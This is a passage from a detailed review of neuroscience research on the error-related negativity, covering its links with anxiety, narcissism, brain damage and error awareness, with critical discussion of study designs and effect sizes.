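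Many similar studies followed. In *On the relationship between anxiety and error monitoring* (2013), Jason Moser and colleagues pooled 37 of them and found an average correlation of −0.25 between anxiety and the ERN. The correlation was −0.35 in studies of OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or scores on questionnaires closely related to worry, but only −0.09 in studies using broader measures that mix worry with bodily tension or low mood. Nearly all the patients were in the first group of studies, but the gap was similar among healthy volunteers alone (−0.30 against −0.10).

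These results suggest that a large ERN is associated more with worry than with bodily arousal, such as a racing heart. But the second group of studies did not measure bodily arousal separately, and only two studies had compared worry directly with another form of anxiety. Half of the studies had 40 participants or fewer, and small studies tend to exaggerate an effect if journals mainly publish the ones that find it.

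Saunders and Inzlicht tested for this kind of publication bias in 2020, using 58 published and unpublished studies. The average correlation was about −0.19, and they concluded that the true association was probably smaller. After they corrected for the bias, the association remained only for some types of anxiety and some groups of people.

*Flanker task parameters are related to the strength of association* (Buzzell, Niu and colleagues, 2024) used the 46 flanker studies from the same database to test whether the correlation between anxiety and the ERN depended on details of the task. The overall correlation was −0.21, so anxiety would explain about 4 percent of the variance in the ERN. The correlation was −0.24 when participants received a message about their performance after each block of trials, such as an instruction to respond faster, and −0.09 when they did not. The studies without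 such messages also showed signs of publication bias, and their correlation was no longer significant after correcting for it.

Performance messages may remind anxious people that someone is judging them. Alternatively, calm people may relax their monitoring when told to hurry, while anxious people don't. In an experiment that Buzzell and colleagues describe, instructions to respond quickly shrank the ERN substantially in healthy people but only modestly in patients with OCD. Either explanation could be right, and laboratories that give performance messages may also differ from the others in unrecorded ways.

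Recent larger studies have produced less consistent results. Härpfer, Carsten and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Performance Monitoring as a Transdiagnostic Risk Marker*, compared four groups of 39 people: those with OCD, those with social anxiety disorder, those with a specific phobia (such as a fear of spiders) and a control group. They had predicted that the ERN would be larger in the first two groups, where worry is more prominent, but found no reliable differences between the groups. When they removed five controls who had other disorders, the phobia group came closest to differing from the remaining controls (−4.6 microvolts against −2.6), although phobia should matter least if worry enlarges the wave. After adding data from an earlier study, they found a weak link between worry and the ERN in 181 women (r = −0.15) and none in 65 men.

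In *A network analysis of affective and motivational individual differences and error monitoring*, Grabowska, Sondej and Senderecka (2024) tried to find out which traits are directly linked to the ERN. Anxious people also tend to be sad, perfectionist and sensitive to punishment, so a correlation between the ERN and one of these traits may be due to another. The researchers gave 29 questionnaire measures to 236 healthy adults and looked for links with the ERN that remained after accounting for the other measures. The ERN was larger in people who ruminated more, had more obsessive thoughts and were less sensitive to reward. It had no direct link with general anxiety.

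The association between the ERN and anxiety is therefore probably real but small, and it seems to involve repetitive negative thinking more than fear. None of these questionnaires measures how someone feels after pressing the wrong key. The closest is a scale of concern over mistakes, which measures how much people treat a mistake as a personal failure. Moser's group later cited three studies in which such concerns were unrelated to the ERN, although other researchers have linked the ERN to perfectionism.

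### Whether anxious people handle errors better

Moser's group also pooled the behavioural results. Across 29 samples with 1,668 people, anxiety was almost unrelated to the error rate (r = −0.02, 95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.03). People who worried more made slightly fewer errors (r = −0.08), as the distress theory predicts, but worry would explain less than 1 percent of the variance. In studies with broader measures of anxiety, more anxious people tended to make slightly more errors (r = 0.08). Reaction times did not differ reliably either.

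However, error rates are a crude measure of monitoring. Experimenters often tell people who make few errors to speed up and people who make many to be more careful, which pushes everyone towards the same rate and could hide a real advantage among those who mind mistakes more. Error rates also depend on how good people are at the task, not only on how they respond to their mistakes. Accuracy on the trial after an error is a better measure.

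Robins, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Opposing effects of childhood abuse and neglect on neural performance monitoring*, reported both the ERN and task performance in one of the largest samples so far, 782 young adults tested at ten German laboratories. People who remembered more abuse in childhood had a larger ERN, and people who remembered more neglect had a smaller one. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that abuse makes children vigilant for harm, whereas neglect deprives them of feedback to learn from. Neither kind of adversity was related to overall accuracy, the number of errors or accuracy after an error (all correlations were weaker than 0.04). The study shows that experiences linked to a larger or smaller ERN need not go with any noticeable difference in performance, although remembered abuse is not a measure of distress about mistakes.

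Severe OCD may even go with worse performance. In *Error‐Related Brain Potentials as Biomarkers of Pathology Severity and Treatment Resistance*, Wassouf, Vibert and colleagues (2026) compared 26 patients with 26 controls of similar age and education. When the surrounding arrows pointed the wrong way, the patients erred on 33 percent of trials and the controls on 18 percent. The patients were much more anxious, but their ERN was not reliably larger. Their error positivity (Pe) was almost absent over the middle of the scalp (0.3 microvolts, against 1.5 in the controls).

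Wassouf and colleagues took this as a sign that the patients were less aware of their errors, but did not ask them to report errors. All the patients took medication and many had not responded to treatment, so drugs or general trouble concentrating could explain the results. Other studies have found a normal or larger Pe in OCD. The experiment is still hard to reconcile with the idea that more distress brings better monitoring, unless the benefit disappears when distress becomes severe.

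Slowing after errors gives little support either to the idea that people who mind mistakes more monitor them better. The four groups in Härpfer and colleagues' 2025 comparison slowed down equally and were equally accurate. Participants with a close relative who had an anxiety disorder or a related condition slowed down more after errors but were no more accurate overall.

### Compensating effort or sensitivity to threat

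Moser's group proposed the compensatory error-monitoring hypothesis to explain why worriers have a larger ERN but perform about the same as everyone else. According to this hypothesis, worry distracts people by taking up working memory, the limited capacity for holding information in mind, which leaves less of it for keeping the goal of the task active. Worriers therefore prepare less well for each trial and rely more on bringing the goal back to mind when something goes wrong. When they make an error, they process the stimulus more intensely. This activates the correct response more strongly while the wrong one is still active, and the resulting conflict enlarges the ERN. The extra effort makes up for the poorer preparation, so they perform normally.

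To test the first step, the group gave 29 students something neutral to keep in mind instead of worries. Before each flanker trial, the students memorised five digits, either in numerical order (easy) or in random order (hard). After the trial, they saw one of the digits and typed the one that came after it. The ERN was larger when the digits were in random order, while the correct-response negativity (CRN) did not change. Students whose brain activity during memorising differed more between the easy and hard orders also showed a larger increase in the ERN (r = −0.51).

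This shows that a larger ERN doesn't have to come from a more emotional reaction to errors, although the harder condition may also have been more frustrating. The proposed mechanism is less certain. In the conflict-monitoring model, weaker attention makes the ERN smaller, so the hypothesis works only if attention is weaker before the response and then strengthens almost immediately. The ERN comes so quickly that an error has very little time to trigger the extra processing that is supposed to enlarge it.

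The group also looked at the university grades of 59 students. If a large ERN reflects effort that compensates for worry, it should matter most for students who worry a lot. They split the students at the median for worry and for the ERN and compared grade averages:

| | Smaller ERN | Larger ERN |
|---|---|---|
| Less worry | 3.15 | 3.31 |
| More worry | 2.83 | 3.32 |

As predicted, worriers with a small ERN had the lowest grades. The correlation between the ERN and grades was −0.44 among worriers and −0.17 among the others, but with about 30 students in each half, the difference is not significant. The ERN and grades may also be correlated because conscientious students try harder both in their studies and in the laboratory.

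Proudfit, Inzlicht and Mennin (2013), in *Anxiety and error monitoring*, argued that this explanation has the order wrong. (Proudfit is the later surname of Hajcak, of the startle experiments.) In their view, an error is an uncertain threat, and people differ from early on in how sensitive they are to such threats. A large ERN reflects high sensitivity, and worry comes later as a poor way of coping with it.

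They noted that clinically anxious six-year-olds, most of whom had phobias, already had a larger ERN at an age when children may not yet worry in words. They also argued that the ERN behaves like an inherited trait. About half of the variation in its size appears to be heritable, a person's ERN stays fairly stable over two years or more, and healthy relatives of OCD patients have a larger ERN too. Experience also seems to matter, since errors that experimenters had punished continued to produce a larger ERN after the punishment stopped.

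Moser, Moran and colleagues (2014) replied in *The case for compensatory processes in the relationship between anxiety and error* that a general sensitivity to threat does not explain why worry has the closest link with the ERN. They also reanalysed the original startle experiment, a central piece of evidence for the threat account, and found that removing one participant weakened the correlation between the ERN and startle from −0.38 to −0.07. With this figure, the rough average across the three startle experiments weakens from −0.26 to about −0.16, and its confidence interval includes zero. Removing a participant after seeing the data can mislead, but a correlation that depends on one person is weak evidence.

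Another of their arguments is less convincing. In an experiment by Endrass and colleagues, healthy people had a larger ERN when errors cost them money, but patients with OCD did not. Moser and colleagues argued that people who are especially sensitive to threat should have reacted more strongly to the fines, and that the patients were already trying as hard as they could, so their ERN did not grow. But the result doesn't favour either side, because the threat account can explain it in the same way. If patients already treat an ordinary slip as a serious threat, a small fine may add little.

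The evidence from children is also mixed. Moser and colleagues pointed out that Proudfit's own laboratory had found a larger ERN than usual in one study of anxious or anxiety-prone children under ten, a smaller one in another and no difference in a third. A stable, heritable ERN is consistent with either account, since a tendency to compensate could also run in families.

Later findings haven't settled the dispute. Moser's group added that worry is largely verbal, so it activates the left side of the brain and primes the right hand, which should make right-hand errors harder to suppress. This predicts a stronger link between anxiety and the ERN in tasks that use both hands, and Buzzell and colleagues found one (−0.24, against −0.11 with one hand). But the difference just missed significance in studies that measured worry specifically, where it should be clearest. The mismatch theory of the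 ERN could also explain the stronger link with two hands, since two hands produce a bigger mismatch than two fingers of the same hand.

The compensation account is also hard to refute with performance data alone. It can explain normal performance in worriers as full compensation, worse performance as partial compensation, and better performance as overcompensation. A fair test would have to measure the lost capacity and the extra effort separately.

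The disagreement matters less than it seems for whether distress helps, because neither account predicts that people who worry more will perform better. Moser's group argues that worry harms performance and that effort makes up for the harm. Proudfit and colleagues argue that anxious people register errors as more threatening, but their argument does not depend on anxious people correcting errors better.

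### When symptoms improve and the wave does not

Treatment lets researchers follow the same people as their distress changes. Hajcak and colleagues (2008) studied children and adolescents with OCD who received cognitive-behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Their symptoms improved, but their ERN stayed as large as before. Later studies of anxiety and OCD in adults found the same, even after 12 to 30 sessions. Many researchers concluded that a large ERN is a lasting sign of vulnerability and not part of the illness itself.

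Moser's group raised three objections to this reading of the 2008 study. After treatment, the patients' average score was still close to the threshold for a diagnosis, so many were far from well. The therapy aimed to reduce symptoms, not to change how patients control their attention, so there was little reason to expect a change in the ERN. The link between anxiety and the ERN may also be different in children. The first and third objections are weaker now that the same pattern has been found in adults after successful treatment. The second still stands and has some evidence behind it, since several studies have reduced the ERN by training people to direct their attention away from threatening material.

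The group also predicted that relieving worry would shrink the ERN, for example by having people write about their worries before the task. Experiments with this kind of writing have given inconsistent results.

A more direct approach is to change how people think about mistakes. In the first attempts, participants completed a single computer lesson about errors and were tested on the same day. The ERN became smaller in adults, but the researchers did not ask them how they felt about errors. Children reported less sensitivity to errors, but their ERN did not change.

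Härpfer, Kausche and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting self-reported and neural error sensitivity*, extended the lesson to three 20-minute online sessions within a week, with exercises in between. The first session presented mistakes as normal and useful. The second covered habits such as avoiding situations where one might fail. In the third, participants planned how they would deal with future mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned 237 people, mostly students, to the training or to a waiting list.

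Concern over mistakes fell in the training group, from 36.7 points to 33.9, and did not change on the waiting list. Worry also fell slightly. Both were still lower eight weeks later, but about 60 percent of participants did not complete that follow-up, so the researchers had to estimate many of the scores. A smaller group of 69 people also did a flanker task before and after the week:

| Measure | Training | Waiting list |
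|---|---|---|
| Concern over mistakes (points) | 35.0 → 32.8 | 32.2 → 32.8 |
| ERN (µV) | −3.5 → −3.8 | −3.7 → −3.8 |
| Pe (µV) | 3.4 → 2.0 | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| Slowing after an error (ms) | 57 → 28 | 38 → 28 |
| Correct responses | 91% → 94% | 92% → 93% |

The ERN did not shrink, although the researchers had predicted it would. The Pe and the slowing after errors did decrease more in the training group. Härpfer and colleagues suggested that the training affects the later evaluation of an error but not its early detection.

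That explanation is plausible, but the table suggests a simpler one. The training group happened to start with a larger Pe and more slowing, and ended up close to the waiting-list group. Unusually high scores tend to move back towards the average on retesting, so part of the decrease may have nothing to do with the training. The Pe measurement was also unreliable, with a correlation of 0.4 or less between odd and even trials, and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

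The result most relevant to the distress theory is that people who became less concerned about mistakes did not become less accurate. Their accuracy rose by about three percentage points, though this improvement was not reliably larger than the waiting-list group's. This is better evidence than a comparison between anxious and calm people, because the training was randomly assigned. It is still limited, because the reduction in concern was small, people who know they have been trained may report the effect they think the training should have had, and the questionnaire covered mistakes in everyday life, not slips in the flanker task.

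The trial is also a problem for the compensation account, which predicts a smaller ERN when worry falls. But worry fell by only about two points on average in the full sample, so the expected change in the ERN may have been too small to detect.

### Psychopathy and narcissism

The theory also predicts that people who mind mistakes less will monitor them worse. Psychopathy looks like a good test case, because people with psychopathy tend to show little fear or remorse. Härpfer and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research has linked it to a smaller ERN. But the ERN also tends to be smaller in people with substance use disorders or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and in healthy people who are impulsive, and impulsiveness is common in psychopathy. Impulsive people may pay less attention to the task, which would shrink the wave whether or not they mind making mistakes.

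People with strong narcissistic traits have a high opinion of themselves, so they might dismiss their errors as unimportant. But if their confidence hides insecurity, they might be especially alert to errors. Researchers often distinguish narcissistic admiration, which means seeking praise and status, from narcissistic rivalry, which means protecting one's status by putting others down.

Mück, Mattes and colleagues (2023), in *Narcissism and the perception of failure*, gave 89 students false performance feedback meant to threaten their self-image. Students who scored higher on rivalry had a larger ERN. The researchers also expected students high in admiration to have a smaller Pe because they would keep their errors out of awareness. However, the Pe was unrelated to either trait.

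Two later experiments, described in *Narcissism Is Associated With Blunted Error‐Related Brain Activity* (2025), found the opposite for the ERN, which was smaller in students with higher overall narcissism scores (correlations of 0.22 among 144 people and 0.30 among 50). Neither experiment deliberately threatened the students' self-image, which may explain the difference, since narcissistic people might pay little attention to a mistake until it makes them look bad. Mück's participants had also answered the narcissism questionnaire before the task rather than after it, which might have made them more self-conscious.

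The 2025 experiments fit the idea that narcissistic people resist learning from mistakes, but the behavioural results do not show it. Narcissism was unrelated to the number of errors in either experiment. If a smaller ERN meant poorer monitoring, one might expect more narcissistic students to make more errors.

The researchers' selection of participants weakens this test, especially in the second experiment. Of the 120 students they recruited, they excluded 28 who made no errors and 34 who made fewer than six, too few for a reliable ERN. This removed the most accurate students from the analysis, which would have made any link between narcissism and accuracy harder to find. None of the three experiments established that narcissistic students felt less bad about their errors, either. Both research teams inferred this from theories of narcissism and from the ERN itself.

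### What differences between people can reveal

A correlation across people does not show what happens within a person. Skilled typists usually type faster than beginners and make fewer mistakes, but any typist who speeds up will make more. Similarly, anxious people might perform no better than calm people even if a moment of annoyance helps each of them concentrate. Anxious and calm people also differ in many other ways, such as how hard they try and how easily worries distract them, and these differences could cancel out the benefit.

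The direction of cause is also uncertain. In the first narcissism experiment, people who made more errors had a smaller ERN (r = 0.21). A strong error signal may prevent mistakes. Alternatively, if rare errors produce a larger ERN, as the reinforcement-learning theory predicts, making few mistakes may enlarge the ERN. Close attention to the task could also produce both a large ERN and few errors.

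Large samples can still rule out some versions of the theory. In pooled data from more than 1,600 people, the link between anxiety and performance is close to zero. If ordinary differences in distress strongly affected how well people monitor errors, the link should be at least moderate, unless something else cancelled it almost exactly. People are therefore unlikely to catch more mistakes in general if they become more anxious about them.

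The same data are much weaker evidence on whether people need a small amount of distress to monitor their mistakes. If a faint twinge is enough for good monitoring, and nearly everyone feels one, then additional distress would make no difference and the correlation would be zero even though the twinge was essential. Students who score high on a narcissism questionnaire probably still feel something when they make a mistake. To test whether the twinge is necessary, researchers would need to find people who have no unpleasant reaction to their errors and see whether they still notice and correct them.

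## 2001 to 2025: errors noticed without the ERN, and the ERN without awareness

A person who makes a mistake in a flanker task usually produces an ERN, corrects the mistake, knows she has made it and responds more slowly on the next trial. Each of these reactions could depend on the one before, or they could be largely separate responses to the same mistake. To find out, researchers have looked for mistakes that produce only some of the reactions.

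Much of this work concerns error awareness, the conscious knowledge that one has just made a mistake. Experimenters usually measure it through error signalling, in which people press a key or speak to report that their last response was wrong.

### Mistakes that people do not report

Ordinary reaction-time tasks are poorly suited to studying unnoticed errors, because people notice most of their slips. *Error awareness and the insula* (Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier, 2013) reports that people usually notice 90 percent or more of their errors in the flanker task. In 2001, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues avoided this problem by studying eye movements. In their task, a spot suddenly appears on one side of a screen and participants have to look to the other side. Their eyes often jump to the spot first and then change direction so quickly that the participants don't notice the error.

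The ERN was about as large after errors that participants failed to report as after errors they reported, but only the reported errors produced a clear error positivity (Pe). Other laboratories found similar results with button presses. Dhar, Wiersema and Pourtois (2011), in *Cascade of Neural Events Leading from Error Commission to Subsequent Awareness*, tested 14 adults and found a Pe only after the errors that participants reported. Many researchers therefore believed for years that the ERN follows every error automatically and that only the Pe is related to awareness.

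Wessel and colleagues got a different result in 2011 with the same kind of eye-movement task. They found a larger ERN after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, in the same experiment where the heart slowed only after noticed errors. One difference was that Nieuwenhuis's participants pressed a key only when they noticed an error, whereas Wessel's judged every response. Someone who is unsure, or who runs out of time before the next trial, may not press the key, so some errors counted as unnoticed may have been noticed.

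Suppose noticed errors produce an ERN of −6 microvolts and unnoticed errors produce one of −2. If people noticed half of the errors they failed to report, the unreported errors would average −4, and a small study could easily miss the difference between −4 and −6. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, questioned whether the ERN shows that the brain detects errors unconsciously at all.

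Awareness also comes in degrees. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, participants pressed one key for numbers below 55 and another for numbers above it, but had to press a third key for 49, 62 and any number that appeared twice in a row. They then judged whether each response had been right. They noticed only 58 percent of their errors. Among the 32 participants with EEG recordings, the ERN was slightly larger after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, a difference of borderline significance. The increase was clearer when they also made the judgement quickly, which probably means they were sure of it.

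Small samples may explain some of the disagreement. *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study* (Dali, Brosnan and colleagues, 2022) describes three earlier brain-imaging studies by the same group. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) responded equally to noticed and unnoticed errors in samples of 13 and 16 people, but more strongly to noticed errors in a sample of 27 and in the three samples combined. With 402 new participants, Dali and colleagues again found a stronger response to noticed errors. As in other scanner studies, this difference could arise during the ERN or later.

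The type of task probably matters too, because people miss errors for different reasons:

| Task | Why people miss errors | Is the ERN smaller after unreported errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or masked stimuli | They can't see the stimulus well | Usually |
| Looking away from a spot | The wrong glance is brief and quickly corrected | Sometimes |
| Several rules at once | They lose track of a rule | Usually not |

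When the stimulus is hard to see, people often don't know what the correct response was. This should make errors harder to notice and also weaken the ERN, which in most theories depends on information about the correct response. The ERN and awareness would then be correlated even if neither caused the other.

In 2013, Charles and colleagues showed people a digit followed by a mask, a second image that makes the first hard or impossible to see. Participants classified the digit and judged whether they had made an error. The ERN appeared only on trials where they reported seeing the digit. When they had not seen it, their judgments about whether they had made an error were still slightly better than chance. This is almost the reverse of the 2001 result, because participants had some information about their errors without an ERN.

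### Error awareness as a decision

People can be more or less strict in deciding whether to report an error. In 2010, Steinhauser and Yeung used this to investigate what the Pe reflects. Participants compared the brightness of two stimuli and reported their errors. The researchers used payments to make them report errors either readily or only when fairly sure.

Suppose four errors leave a person with 2, 4, 6 and 8 units of evidence that she made a mistake. If she reports an error whenever the evidence exceeds 3, she reports the last three, which average 6 units. If she raises the threshold to 5, she reports only the last two, which average 7. The average over all four errors is 5 either way. If the Pe reflects evidence, a higher threshold should therefore enlarge the Pe for reported errors without changing the average Pe over all errors. If the Pe reflects the decision to call something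 an error, the average over all errors should shrink, because fewer errors lead to that decision.

The results matched the first prediction. The ERN did not change with the standard, so how willing people are to admit a mistake seems to have little effect on it.

Many researchers have since adopted this view of the Pe. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, argue that the Pe reflects evidence that continues to build up after a person has responded. The number-task researchers trained a computer program to tell from the EEG whether a participant had noticed an error. Consistent with this view, the program did best about 260 milliseconds after the response, in the middle of the Pe. It was right only 64 percent of the time, and chance was 50 percent, so a single recording contains limited information about what someone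 knows.

Steinhauser and Yeung's follow-up, *Error awareness as evidence accumulation*, compares two proposals about where the evidence of an error comes from. In one, which builds on Rabbitt and Vyas's idea of a committee vote, an internal correction reveals the error. In the other, the evidence is the conflict between the incorrect and correct responses. Both assume that the person works out the correct response at some point, but people can sometimes know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

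### Errors with an invisible target

In 2018, Di Gregorio, Maier and Steinhauser studied errors that people could recognize without knowing the correct response. They used a flanker task with three keys and told participants that pressing the key for the flanking letters was always wrong. On a third of the trials, a mask replaced the middle letter from the start, so participants could not know which key was right, but pressing the flankers' key was certainly an error. These errors produced a Pe but no detectable ERN.

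The researchers had not asked participants to report their errors, so the experiment could not show whether they noticed them. Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, repeated it with error signalling. Suppose the letters P and W go with the left key, M and V with the middle key, and X and K with the right key. A trial went as follows:

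1. A row such as MMMPMMM appeared. The correct response was the left key, because the middle letter was P.
2. A mask replaced the P after 133 or 250 milliseconds. On a third of the trials, the mask was there from the start and the row contained no P at all.
3. The participant pressed a key, and guessed if she had not seen the middle letter.
4. The screen went blank for 700 milliseconds, and then she reported whether her response had been correct, wrong or impossible to judge.

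When the target was invisible, participants pressed the flankers' key on 31 percent of trials. Most of the analysis concerns the 21 of 33 people who reliably reported these errors. The table gives the waves as differences from correct trials, in microvolts. It includes only the flanker errors that people reported and only the guesses they were unsure about.

| Response | Reported as wrong | ERN | Pe |
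|---|---|---|---|
| Flankers' key, target visible | 84% | −1.25 | 2.75 |
| Flankers' key, target invisible | 82% | −0.08 | 2.43 |
| Another key, target invisible | 3% | −0.07 | 1.54 |

People reported flanker errors about as often whether or not they had seen the target. The Pe was also about the same size in both cases, but the ERN was missing when the target was invisible. When people guessed with another key, they said they were unsure 93 percent of the time, and the Pe was intermediate in size. This fits the evidence account, since such a guess has a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

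The missing ERN is less certain than it appears in the table. People can respond correctly to an invisible target only by luck, so Dumsky and colleagues had to compare the errors with correct trials from another condition, and they chose the 133-millisecond one. Compared with correct trials from the 250-millisecond condition, the invisible-target errors did produce a slightly more negative wave (−0.55 microvolts). The researchers had reasons for using the 133-millisecond condition, but the result depends on that choice.

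The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.4 microvolts. This excludes an ERN as large as the −1.75 microvolts found when the target was visible for 250 milliseconds, but just fails to exclude the −0.55 microvolts found at 133 milliseconds. A direct test of whether hiding the target affected the ERN more than the Pe narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). But the 2018 experiment had already found the same pattern in a different sample. The ERN is probably absent or very small here, and in either case people who reported 82 percent of their errors can't have relied on it much.

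The mismatch and conflict theories of the ERN both explain this result. When the middle letter is hidden, the brain has no particular correct response to compare with the one it made, and none becomes active to compete with it. The reinforcement-learning theory explains the result less easily, because pressing the flankers' key turns a fair chance of success into certain failure, which should lower the expected reward and produce an ERN. The theory's supporters could reply that the signal depends on well-practised links between stimuli and responses, and that working out an error from a rule takes too long to affect it.

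The result is more of a problem for the idea that awareness always arises from the ERN. Yeung and colleagues had proposed that people detect errors by adding up the conflict after a response. People may detect many ordinary slips this way, but it can't be the only way. A cook may feel her hand going to the salt when the recipe calls for sugar, but if she finds an unused egg on the counter, she can only infer that she left it out.

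The 12 people whom Dumsky and colleagues excluded noticed errors about as well as everyone else when they could see the target. When they could not see it, they rarely noticed errors and their Pe was smaller. They may have forgotten the rule about flankers or relied more heavily on knowing the correct response, but both explanations are tentative because the group was so small.

### Damage to the rostral ACC

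Brain damage allows a different test because it can permanently remove part of the error response. Two earlier studies had found a reduced ERN in patients with damage to the rostral ACC but did not measure error awareness. Another study found normal error awareness in four patients with ACC damage but did not record EEG. Three of these patients had damage mainly on the left side, so the right side might still have produced an ERN.

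Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, measured the ERN and error awareness in the same people. They tested seven men in whom a burst blood vessel had damaged the rostral ACC and the nearby ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on both sides in six of them. The comparison groups were seven healthy men and seven men with brain damage outside the frontal lobes. After each of 512 trials of an arrow flanker task, participants said "correct" or "wrong" in Italian.

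| Measure | Rostral ACC damage | Damage elsewhere | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave after errors (µV) | −3.7 | −6.1 | −4.4 |
| Wave after correct responses (µV) | −1.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Difference (µV) | −1.8 | −10.6 | −9.6 |
| Error signalling (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.0 |
| Gain in accuracy after an error (percentage points) | −1.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The patients' ERN difference between errors and correct responses was less than a fifth as large as the other groups', yet they reported their errors just as well. They also had a normal Pe and spontaneously corrected about as many errors as the other groups.

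These patients still had an ERN, and it was not reliably smaller than in the other groups. The difference between their waves after errors and after correct responses was smaller mainly because they produced a similar wave after correct responses. If that wave were enough to make people think they had made a mistake, the patients should often have called correct responses wrong, but they did not.

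The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether emotion helps people do better. The two comparison groups were more accurate after errors and the patients were not, although all three groups slowed down. Maier and colleagues suggested that the rostral ACC normally sends the regions that produce the ERN information about how emotionally significant an error is, and that people need this information to improve. Without it, those regions would respond the same way to every action.

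This is some of the best evidence that a brain region involved in emotion contributes to self-correction, but it has several weaknesses. The figure for accuracy after errors comes from only six patients, because the seventh corrected every error and had no suitable trials. The damaged area also helps people judge the value of their options, which need not involve feeling anything. Mismatched arrows slowed these seven patients by 99 milliseconds, compared with 66 in healthy men and 48 in the other patients, so the seven may have had general trouble controlling their attention. Nobody measured how they felt about their errors.

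In studies cited by Maier and colleagues, by contrast, damage to the side of the prefrontal cortex impaired both the ERN and error awareness, and often error correction too. This region may supply information about the correct response that the ERN and error awareness both normally rely on.

### Stopping the wrong action

If people can report and correct errors without a normal ERN, the ERN may instead reflect an attempt to stop the wrong action. Hochman, Vaidya and Fellows (2014) tested this in *Evidence for a Role for the Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex* by varying how much movement an error involved. Eighteen people responded to arrows with one or two fingers of the left or right hand. The flanking arrows could prompt a one-finger or two-finger error, and the correct response could also involve one or two fingers.

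If the ERN helps to start the correct response, its size should depend on how many fingers that response needs. If it helps to stop the wrong response, its size should depend on how many fingers the error involved. The results supported the second prediction. Two-finger errors produced a larger ERN. Nobody had told people to correct their errors, and they corrected two-finger errors less often. The number of fingers in the correct response had no consistent effect on ERN size or how often people corrected errors.

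However, two-finger errors also came from different stimuli, since the researchers used double arrowheads to signal two fingers. The larger ERN could therefore reflect what people saw rather than what they did. Conflict theory could also explain it, because a more strongly activated wrong response produces more conflict.

In *Error‐Related Brain Activity Indicates Immediate Auto‐Cancellation of Action Slips* (2025), Pfister, Foerster and colleagues analysed how long 30 people held down keys in a letter task, looking for signs that they stopped their errors. Correct key presses lasted 142 milliseconds on average and wrong ones 120, so people seemed to cut their errors short. The researchers then divided each person's errors into shorter and longer presses. The ERN was −4.2 microvolts after the shorter presses and −1.2 after the longer ones, and it peaked 23 milliseconds earlier after the shorter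 presses.

Pfister and colleagues also separated brain activity tied to pressing the key from activity tied to releasing it. Most of the ERN was tied to the press, but a small part (1.5 microvolts) was tied to the release. Correct responses did not produce this small part, so releasing a key cannot by itself explain it. A version of the conflict model reproduced only the part tied to pressing. The researchers concluded that the ERN reflects both the detection of an error and an immediate attempt to cancel it.

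This result may be compatible with the experiment on fingers, although Hochman's participants had a larger ERN after errors that they corrected less often and Pfister's had a larger ERN after errors that they cut short. The ERN could be larger when the wrong action is harder to stop, and people may correct such actions less often even if they try harder to stop them. It could also be larger when people try harder to stop the same action, which would end the error sooner.

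Neither experiment shows that the ERN causes the stopping. When people have clearer information about the correct response, they may both cancel an error faster and produce a larger ERN. But the idea offers another explanation for why the ERN grows when errors have worse consequences. Pfister and colleagues suggest that people try harder to cancel these errors. They might do so because the errors feel worse, or just because they treat them as more important to avoid.

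### Whether slowing down helps

Slowing down after an error may not be a sign of good control, because results from two very different tasks suggest that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for becoming more accurate. Maier's patients slowed down but did not become more accurate, and the monkeys that Michelet and colleagues studied became more accurate without reliably slowing down.

Some of the slowing after an error isn't a reaction to it. In Pfister's data, people took 435 milliseconds to respond just before an error and 460 just after it, while their usual pace on nearby trials was 443. About a third of the 25-millisecond gap therefore comes from people having been unusually fast before the error.

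Another part of the slowing may come from surprise. In 2009, Notebaert and colleagues made a task so hard that errors were more common than correct responses, and people slowed down after correct responses. Distraction by an unexpected success explains this more easily than caution does.

Awareness may also affect how much people slow down after an error. In the number task, people slowed by about 12 milliseconds after errors they noticed and did not slow reliably after unnoticed ones. Their accuracy did not reliably improve after either kind. After noticed errors, mismatched trials slowed them more than usual, whereas better focus would have reduced that slowing. Dali and colleagues found more slowing after unnoticed errors, but their participants had to press a special key after noticed ones, which makes the comparison unreliable.

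### Error signals in single neurons

In 2019, Fu and colleagues reported single-neuron recordings from epilepsy patients doing a Stroop task without feedback, which offer a closer look at how the brain gets from detecting an error to adjusting. Some neurons fired differently after errors, and others responded on the next trial according to whether the previous response had been wrong. Patients slowed down more when the firing of error neurons in the midcingulate cortex was more closely coordinated with the ERN recorded there.

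In a second study in 2022, Fu and colleagues recorded from neurons in patients during two different tasks. Some neurons signalled errors in both tasks and others in only one, and the two kinds were mixed together. The brain can therefore represent both that something went wrong and, to some extent, what went wrong. The general signal would be equally consistent with a system that evaluates errors negatively and with a purely informational error code.

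These recordings mainly link error signals to slowing, which may not be useful. In monkeys, though, errors were less likely on trials where the cells had responded more strongly to the warning signal beforehand. Either the cells helped the monkey concentrate, or they were more active because it was already concentrating.

### Awareness, the body and felt distress

A person who doesn't know she has made a mistake can hardly be upset about it. She might feel vaguely uneasy without knowing why, but an ERN after such an error is hard to describe as distress about the error. People also often redirect their eyes after a wrong glance they didn't notice, and they stop many wrong muscle movements they never become aware of. Unless they notice far more than they report, they can stop and correct at least some errors without feeling bad about them.

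The brain could evaluate an event negatively without the person being aware of it. Some part of the brain distinguishes unreported errors from correct responses, but this doesn't show whether that part treats the errors as bad, which startle or word-sorting experiments might.

Errors without an ERN are equally ambiguous. Dumsky's participants knew they had pressed the wrong key, and they may have been as annoyed as they would be by any other mistake. If so, people would not need an ERN to feel bad about an error, and distress would depend more on awareness. The earlier finding that people with a larger Pe sweated more after errors would fit this. But Dumsky's experiment included no ratings of feeling or measures of bodily threat responses.

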